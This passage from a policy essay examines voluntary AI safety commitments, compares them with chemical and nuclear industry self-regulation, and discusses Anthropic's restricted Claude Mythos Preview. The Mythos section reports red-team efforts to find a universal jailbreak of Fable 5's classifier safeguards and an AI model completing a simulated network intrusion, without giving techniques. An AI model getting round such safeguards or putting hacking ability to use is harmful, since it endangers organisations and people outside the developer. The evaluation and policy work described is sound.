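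OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm than before. It would make an adjustment only after confirming that the situation had really changed and concluding that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

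Under these conditions, the clause does not let OpenAI simply match its worst competitor. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them, and its leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers see the same flaw at all the developers with frameworks, which is that a company need not apply its rules strictly when its competitors do not. They say this encourages a race to the bottom.

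Standards could fall this way without anyone intending it. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards. A second company partly lowers its own safeguards but stays within its framework because it is still the safer of the two. A third compares its next model with both and finds that it adds little risk. Meta's threshold adds to the problem because it applies only when a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so another company's dangerous model can make Meta's count as less dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, however, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

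### When Google reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. Google had promised at the White House to publish a report on each significant new model. In Seoul it affirmed the same practice and promised to be publicly transparent about how it carried out its commitments. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, available to the public without such a report. It published a short model card on 16 April and fuller safety results later.

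Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it intended to publish the model card once the model was generally available. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaching the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

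Google did not clearly break the letter of its promise, because neither text sets a date for the report. The UK government's text requires a company to assess a model before deploying it, and Google said it had done so. But the text makes no exception for experimental releases, and the "experimental" label made little difference to the public, who could already use the model and for three weeks had to take Google's word for the tests. xAI's release of Grok 4 is a clearer case, because the company published no model card with it after committing in its own framework to share evaluation results.

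### Why companies relax: a model with two of them

Anthropic and OpenAI both cited competitors' behaviour as a reason for loosening their promises. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, quantifies Wildeford's point that a company gains by cutting corners when the others don't.

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, can each either restrain themselves, by keeping their promised safeguards and delaying a release when necessary, or relax. The numbers below are invented and represent everything a company cares about, including its sales and its share of the damage if an unsafe model causes a disaster.

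| | B restrains | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A relaxes** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Both companies prefer joint restraint, which is worth 6 to each, to a race, which is worth 3. If B shows restraint, A gets 6 by doing the same and 8 by relaxing, because it reaches the market first. If B relaxes, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 3 by relaxing. A does better by relaxing in either case. B faces the same payoffs, so both relax and get 3. Promises alone do not change this, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

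A penalty can change it. Suppose that a regulator reliably detects a company that relaxes and imposes a penalty worth 4:

| | B restrains | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A relaxes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Now A does better by restraining in either case. It gets 6 instead of 4 if its competitor restrains, and 0 instead of −1 if its competitor relaxes. With a penalty of 2.5, relaxing alone would be worth 5.5, so a company would restrain itself if it expected its competitor to do the same. If it expected the competitor to relax, it would relax too, because it would get 0.5 instead of 0. Only a penalty above 3 makes restraint the better choice whatever the competitor does. Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty, because a company weighs the penalty by the chance of getting caught. If the regulator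 catches one breach in four, the penalty has to exceed 12 to have the same effect. California's SB 53 adds a penalty of this kind, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

A verified mutual promise can work without a fine. A and B agree to restrain themselves for as long as an outside inspector confirms that both are doing so, and if one relaxes, the other is free to follow. B can no longer expect to get 8 by relaxing alone, because A will find out and relax too, so B must choose between 6 if both restrain themselves and 3 if both relax. This depends on fast and reliable inspection. If A learns the truth only after B has launched its model and won the customers, B still gets most of the 8.

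The competitor clauses are more defensible in this light than their critics allow. A promise to show restraint unless others relax is half of a mutual promise, and it protects a careful company from ending up with 0. But the clauses lack an inspector, so each company decides for itself whether a competitor has relaxed, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that one has. The Future of Life Institute reports that in mid-2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for the option of a pause, on condition that competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. None of them committed to stopping first, as the table predicts.

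### Where the model is too simple

The table describes a single choice, but developers face a similar one with every new model. Suppose that each company restrains itself until the other relaxes, and then relaxes for good. A company that relaxes first gains 2 in the current round (8 instead of 6) and loses 3 in every later round (3 instead of 6). The later losses outweigh this gain if the company values each round at more than 40% of the one before. Repeated dealings can therefore sustain restraint without a regulator, provided that each company can see what the other is doing. But if a company believes that the next model will decide the race, later rounds count for little and taking the 8 now looks sensible.

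Reputation works like a small private penalty. If the loss of trust lowers a company's payoff by more than 2, the company no longer gains by being the first to relax. Companies sometimes give up money to keep a stated limit. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But reputation probably protects restraint least once a competitor has relaxed, since customers more easily forgive what everyone is doing. Anthropic also kept its lead in the Future of Life Institute's rankings after dropping the pause, coming first again five months later.

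Customers can encourage or discourage restraint. A bank or hospital may pay more for a model with a good safety record, while a customer who mainly wants the most capable model rewards whichever company releases first. Few buyers can tell how good a developer's safeguards are, so a company that spends heavily on them may get little credit.

The model also assumes that both companies prefer joint restraint to a race, but a company that doubts the danger may not. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Such a company would gain little from a mutual promise, although a large enough penalty would still affect its choice. The real industry also has more than two developers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments. Even if every signatory kept its word, each would still have competitors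 that had not signed.

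## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals and nuclear power

The US chemical and nuclear industries each set up a voluntary safety programme after a disaster, and the results are some of the best evidence on when self-regulation works. Chemical companies at first checked their own compliance, as AI companies do under the Seoul commitments. Nuclear operators let outsiders inspect their plants, and a federal regulator could step in if they resisted.

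### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites polls showing that the American public did not distinguish between individual chemical companies, and that the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

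The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste, but each decided how much to cut and how. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short of the codes.

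King and Lenox tested two opposite predictions. Optimists expected shared know-how and embarrassment in front of fellow executives to raise standards without penalties. Sceptics expected poor performers to join for the reputation and then do little.

The data came from emissions reports that US factories must file with the government, and covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

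Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, but that test was weak because few firms joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

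The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a company could easily have credited Responsible Care for a fall in its own emissions. After 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Lenox mainly credited public pressure and more efficient production for the industry's progress, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

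The programme did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated effect was less than a quarter as large. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year. Members may have taken more care over accidents than over pollution because an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution.

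Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal, but less once the programme existed. Together with the pollution results, this suggests that a voluntary programme can reassure the public without making its members cleaner.

### What outside certification changed

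The association introduced peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not audit companies or look for breaches of regulations. In 1998 a campaign group asked member plants for information that the programme required them to share. Only a quarter were willing and able to provide it, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). From 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent auditor every three years.

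Certification made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions compared with plants outside the programme. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for accidents at 1,136 plants.

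Li and colleagues suggested one possible explanation in 2014, that companies already had good reasons to prevent accidents. Another is that the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have the right procedures and still pollute. The programme still relies on audits, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported outside audits at nearly 1,200 plants. Since 2017 members' emissions of sulphur oxides had fallen by 45% and those of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2%, though more plants were reporting the latter.

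### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the operators of US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every US operator has belonged to it since. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

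INPO writes its standards with the industry's help and aims well above the legal minimum. About every two years, a team visits each plant and compares its work with those standards. Many of the inspectors come from other plants, so they know the job and can bring ideas back to their own plants. The team briefs the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a written report and a numerical rating. Between visits, INPO staff watch the plant's operating data for early signs of decline.

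INPO's members have authorised it to send its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the industry owns collectively, and a poor rating increases what a member pays. If a plant does not improve, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company.

INPO cannot close a reactor, but the NRC can. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator has not reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant by 2000, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

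### How much credit INPO deserves

The United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, as Camacho (2026) notes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near record lows, and by the end of 2024 the typical plant was able to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work had reduced unexpected shutdowns. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

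INPO's contribution is still hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Every operator joined, so researchers cannot make the comparison between members and non-members that King and Lenox made for chemicals. Inspection reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether plants with poor ratings later improved. Serious accidents were rare even before 1979, so their absence since then is little evidence for any single cause. Much of the praise also comes from INPO itself or from a regulator that works closely with it.

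Plants may also have run more for reasons unrelated to safety. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, points out that the industry had built too much capacity and that demand caught up with it in the 1980s. INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The evidence supports calling INPO a serious inspection system that coincided with a large improvement, but it does not show how much of the improvement INPO caused.

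### Whether AI developers meet the same conditions

King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and judge compliance impartially. INPO meets both criteria, but Responsible Care met neither in its first decade.

AI developers have begun to accept some outside inspection. Some let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, test models before release, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts this testing among the foundations for a national law. But US developers can decline the testing, whereas a nuclear operator must accept INPO's inspectors to remain a member. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many AI companies also disclose too little for anyone to verify their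 safety claims. Experience with chemical audits suggests that AI inspectors should test models and safeguards directly, since inspectors who only check whether a company follows its safety framework could miss the same kind of gap.

The inspector also has to be independent of the industry's lobbying. INPO stays out of campaigns to promote nuclear power because they could damage its credibility. In offshore oil, by contrast, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. According to the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, an industry representative said the institute's standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". The commission considered a body like INPO for oil companies, but Claims Journal (2010) reported its co-chair as saying that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

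AI developers pay much less for poor safety than nuclear operators do. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, a nuclear operator buys up to $500 million of liability insurance per site, and the operators of all working reactors share the cost of damage above that, according to American Nuclear Insurers. Each operator therefore has a direct financial interest in the safety of the others. Reddy has proposed adapting this model to AI, but no US law currently makes one developer pay for another's disaster. An industry association would struggle to impose its own fines because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

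RAND, a US research organisation, has outlined other ways to give developers a reason to comply with AI security standards, such as having an industry consortium certify companies that comply or having the government authorise developers for federal use. Certification alone would probably achieve little, given what happened in the chemical industry. It would have more effect if developers without it lost federal customers or paid more for insurance.

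Regulation is a credible threat to AI developers in the EU and several US states, which can already penalise them, but no US federal agency has a power over AI models like the NRC's power to shut a reactor. INPO has always worked alongside a regulator, so the nuclear case is weak evidence for relying on pledges until there is a law. The NRC now plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has justified the cuts partly by the industry's own safety culture. Yet only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors takes part in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. INPO would be a poor substitute for inspections at companies that have not joined it.

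The last condition is that one company's accident hurts all the others. INPO's founding chairman said that each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee". But chemical companies also shared the reputational damage from Bhopal, and their programme still did not make its members cut pollution faster. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to cooperate, but they can use that cooperation to improve public relations or safety.

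AI developers share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. There are also few of them, which makes cooperation easier. But nuclear operators had other circumstances in their favour. They served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets to protect, as Ellis (2015) pointed out in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. One utility could show another how to prevent a fault without losing customers to it. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and some of what they know about safety is closely tied to how they build their models.

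### Where the comparison may mislead

Some of the differences are technical. A reactor stays in one place, so inspectors can visit it and a regulator can shut it down. Customers around the world use an AI model, and anyone who stole its weights could run it elsewhere. Inspecting the developer would therefore cover only part of the risk.

AI's dangers are also newer. INPO has had 45 years to learn from accidents and near misses at similar plants, and it still finds new designs difficult. An adviser to the reactor startup Aalo Atomics told Camacho that adapting INPO's methods to small reactors raises questions that need careful thought. AI models change much faster than reactors. Fathom, an AI governance group, wrote of its own work on the subject that "we don't even know what we don't know yet".

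The dangers of AI are also harder to measure. An inspector can count emergency shutdowns or pounds of a toxic chemical, but there is no agreed unit for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because US law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and they warned that such research would be almost impossible in many industries.

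Researchers who draw on older industries accept that AI is different but think those industries still offer useful lessons. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for lessons in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines so that AI companies need not start from nothing. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use examples from aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry groups can play an important part in AI safety, and they make recommendations for national regulators as well as for the groups.

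INPO's inspection criteria cannot be copied for AI, but the findings about incentives apply more widely. The technical differences mostly make self-regulation harder. If outsiders cannot measure a risk, a company can more easily join a programme, do little and keep the good reputation that membership brings.

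## Claude Mythos Preview and the argument from severe risks to outsiders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Over the previous few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of software flaws that attackers could exploit and that developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected other models to match these abilities before long, perhaps in the hands of people with no commitment to safety, and warned that the fallout "could be severe".

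Many of the flaws had survived years of checking. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the widely used video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic had reported both flaws, and the software's maintainers had fixed them before the announcement.

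Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable tool. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

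### How large the jump was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and considered separately two skills that an attacker needs: finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit (the code or input that takes advantage of it).

The evidence of a jump is strong for exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. People who thought the two models were equal were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests that both models had nearly solved.

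It is less clear how much better the model was than older ones at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a code library that people and AI tools had already checked many times, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

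Epoch AI concludes that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. These improvements still matter because people have to check each report before they fix anything.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

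In the same evaluation, the model failed a simulation built around industrial equipment of the kind infrastructure depends on, although it got stuck in the ordinary computing parts. According to Epoch AI, the version that Glasswing members received later became the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts recorded by AISI.

### The June release, and the order that interrupted it

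On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing members with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to sell Fable 5 widely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own account, the new model beat its rivals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark the company tested.

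Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic estimated this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes for harmless requests. It invited outsiders to attack the safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepted that probably nobody can rule out such methods, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them.

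Within days, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model because it feared that users could bypass the safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed its controls on Fable 5 as well. Fortune (2026) later reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

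### Who decides and who pays

Until 2026, most criticism of voluntary commitments concerned whether companies would keep them. Mythos Preview raised a problem that remains even if a company keeps every promise. The people most at risk from such a model may never have dealt with the company that made it. A customer accepts some risk in return for a useful product and can stop buying it, but a patient whose hospital has to close its emergency department after a cyberattack never agreed to any risk and will probably never learn which model the attackers used. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

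Yet Anthropic alone decided in April how much hacking ability was too much for general release and which organisations would get a head start on repairs, and in June that its new safeguards were good enough. It consulted US officials and let AISI test the model, but neither had to approve the plan. A small hospital or a foreign bank outside Glasswing depended on its software suppliers being on the list or hearing soon from someone who was.

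Anthropic may have chosen well in restricting Claude Mythos Preview to security researchers. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought so on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The objection to leaving such choices to a company is that it cannot lose more than it has, so its interests diverge most from everyone else's when the possible damage is largest.

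An example with invented numbers shows the size of the gap. Suppose that a disaster would cause $500 billion of damage and that the developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. Suppose also that courts would always make it pay that much. More spending on safety lowers the chance of the disaster, but with diminishing returns:

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Expected damage | Spending plus damage | Developer's expected payment | Spending plus payment |
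|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $10bn | $10bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| $0.2bn | 1% | $5bn | **$5.2bn** | $0.5bn | **$0.7bn** |
| $1.2bn | 0.5% | $2.5bn | **$3.7bn** | $0.25bn | **$1.45bn** |
| $4bn | 0.3% | $1.5bn | $5.5bn | $0.15bn | $4.15bn |

Society does best if the developer spends $1.2 billion, which brings the combined cost to its minimum of $3.7 billion. Spending $4 billion would be excessive even for society. But the developer does best by spending only $0.2 billion, because the extra $1 billion would prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage but reduce its own expected payment by only $0.25 billion. It would spend the extra $1 billion only if it could pay more than $200 billion after a disaster.

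A bigger fine would not help, because a $50 billion liability would already bankrupt the developer. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". The remedy has to come before the disaster, for example as a required level of safety, a power to block the release, or compulsory insurance for the full damage. Insurance works only if an insurer is willing to sell it and can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Nuclear operators partly solved this problem by sharing one another's losses.

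The victim of a cyberattack would also find it hard to prove that a particular model made the attack possible and that its developer was at fault. If victims succeeded only one time in ten, the developer in the example would do best to spend nothing on safety. Its expected cost would then be $0.1 billion, compared with $0.25 billion at the next level of safety spending.

The calculation leaves out reputation, employees' consciences and the fear of regulation. It also fits a startup better than a company such as Google, which could pay far more. Someone relying on it would not have predicted that Anthropic would withhold its best model from most customers for two months. It still explains why outsiders might not want to depend on every developer doing the same.

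### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

The strength of the argument depends on how likely the harm is. On 3 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for cyber defence, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Its head, Richard Horne, said that AI was letting attackers find and exploit, at great scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. He said it had not invented new ways to attack. Experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the discovery of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

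Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that security professionals had built to test their own defences. It lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion by themselves, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency wrote that none of the weaknesses involved was "new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

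The targets of AI-enabled attacks include critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, hospitals and emergency response. On 5 December the FBI announced that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting organisations worldwide in several infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI's notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires the term. The FBI did not name the targeted US agencies or the attackers. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

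The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. In December, the agency described a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability.

These reports are good evidence that AI already helps people attack organisations that had no part in building it, but weaker evidence for controlling frontier releases. The NCSC attributed the autumn's attacks largely to freely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who illicitly sell access to companies' models). Withholding Mythos Preview would not have stopped someone using an open model against an old weakness. The intrusions the FBI describes also end in stolen data, which is serious but far short of what lawmakers define as catastrophic risk. The evidence for harm on that scale is still mostly forecasts and tests that suggest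 what a model could do.

### What the biological evidence supports

Misuse of biology could cause a worse disaster than hacking, but there is less evidence about the risk. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it released Fable 5, it extended the block to most requests in biology and chemistry. It said it was worried about well-resourced groups using its models for dangerous research, and that the models had become better at real scientific tasks.

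Anthropic's main published example concerns viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic asked several AI models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and compared their answers with unpublished laboratory results from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. Its Mythos-class models, which had not been trained for the task, did better than sophisticated AI systems built specifically for protein research. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

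The result shows real scientific ability but is several steps away from a weapon. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest trait of a virus to predict in this setting. The task was also done entirely on a computer, so it doesn't show whether someone could carry out the laboratory work with the model's help. An uplift trial comes closer to testing that, but even one with harmless materials would leave out much of what an attacker has to do.

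Companies' risk classifications reflect this uncertainty. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns help for novices, while Anthropic said its worry about Fable 5 was its use by well-resourced groups. A study that found no benefit for novices would be relevant to OpenAI's threshold but much less so to the danger Anthropic described. Each company also decides how much evidence is enough to act on, so a classification is as much a judgement about precaution as a finding.

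Precaution can also harm outsiders. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had helped its protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster, and that nine of fourteen targets had yielded strong drug candidates. It admitted that the broad block on biology was partly meant to let it release Fable 5 quickly. As a result, some researchers lost a useful tool until Anthropic could admit them to a separate programme without those safeguards.

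### Amodei's case for going beyond transparency

Dario Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, the day after the launch of Fable 5. He had been ambivalent about California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic had since backed disclosure laws instead. He now argued that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aeroplanes do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

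Amodei argued that the uncertainty that had justified waiting had shrunk, because Mythos Preview had shown what one severe risk looked like and how to test for it. He wrote that it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models have become strategically important tools for nations. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and perhaps risks from AI systems acting on their own. Congress can take years to pass a law, and in his view policy was already at least a year behind the technology. He welcomed the White House's June executive order on voluntary pre-release testing as a small step, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal that went further.

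Amodei chose aviation as his model because aeroplanes are valuable but can kill many people if a company designs or runs them badly. He does not expect the comparison to last. He wrote that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble nuclear material, and that governments would then need stricter measures than he proposes. He did not want to write those rules yet, for the same reason he had opposed detailed rules in 2024.

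Amodei's essay contains a warning that counts against his own proposal. Anthropic found with its own safety policy that if it fixed requirements in advance, the least important ones could take up 95% of the work, while some of the largest risks were left out. A law is much harder to change than a company's policy. Amodei tries to limit the problem by confining the government's power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three) and by having qualified outsiders do the testing. Someone would still have to decide which results are unacceptable, and a test that is informative in 2026 may be useless a year later. Several of the cyber tests in Epoch AI's review had already become too easy to tell the best models apart.

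Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using fear as marketing. Epoch AI found that the jump in writing exploits was real, which partly rebuts the accusation about marketing. The accusation about dominance is harder to dismiss, because a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a smaller competitor can.

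### Replies to the case for binding rules

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows that a company can restrain itself voluntarily. It found a danger, held the model back, helped defenders and built safeguards, though no law required it to. But this was one decision by one company, and the restraint lasted only until Anthropic judged its own safeguards ready. The February 2026 version of its safety policy also gives competitors' behaviour a larger role in its decisions, so its restraint in April does not guarantee that it would hold back if a rival released first.

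The government also used compulsion before the episode ended. The June order showed that US officials could already stop the use of a model when they wanted to, but it was a crude tool. It restricted use based on nationality, although the concern was that the safeguards might fail, and it led Anthropic to cut off Americans as well. A promise to ensure "alignment" with US interests does little to clarify what the next developer would have to prove. Sceptics of new laws can point out that the government acted within days of the launch, and supporters can answer that a power with a published standard and a right of appeal would be less arbitrary.

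Defenders also gain from these models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models had done a year of security testing in under three weeks, and Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers. By November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. If defenders can find flaws first, delaying a model may leave more software unrepaired. That was Anthropic's reason for giving Mythos Preview to defenders instead of shelving it.

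The benefit is uneven, though, because a repaired program protects only the organisations that install the update, and attackers can move quickly. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urged policymakers to treat the trend as a national security risk requiring urgent action. The balance could be worse in biology, because nobody can update the human immune system overnight the way a company can update its software. Amodei argues that attackers in biology have a strong advantage and that the worst outcome may be much more severe.

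The biological evidence is disputed, so it supports a narrower rule than the cyber evidence does. The dispute is a reason to require tests and outside review, which would produce better evidence, before giving an official the power to block a model on biological grounds alone. Supporters of a blocking power reply that waiting for proof makes sense only if the first failure is survivable.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the most awkward problem for Amodei's plan. Fable 5's safeguards work because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls or through partners. It can send a risky request to a weaker model, keep records for 30 days and turn the model off, as it did in June. It could do none of this with a copy that someone had downloaded. The proposal published with Amodei's essay would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over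 $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The small open models that AISLE tested would probably fall below those limits, and a foreign developer could ignore a US order.

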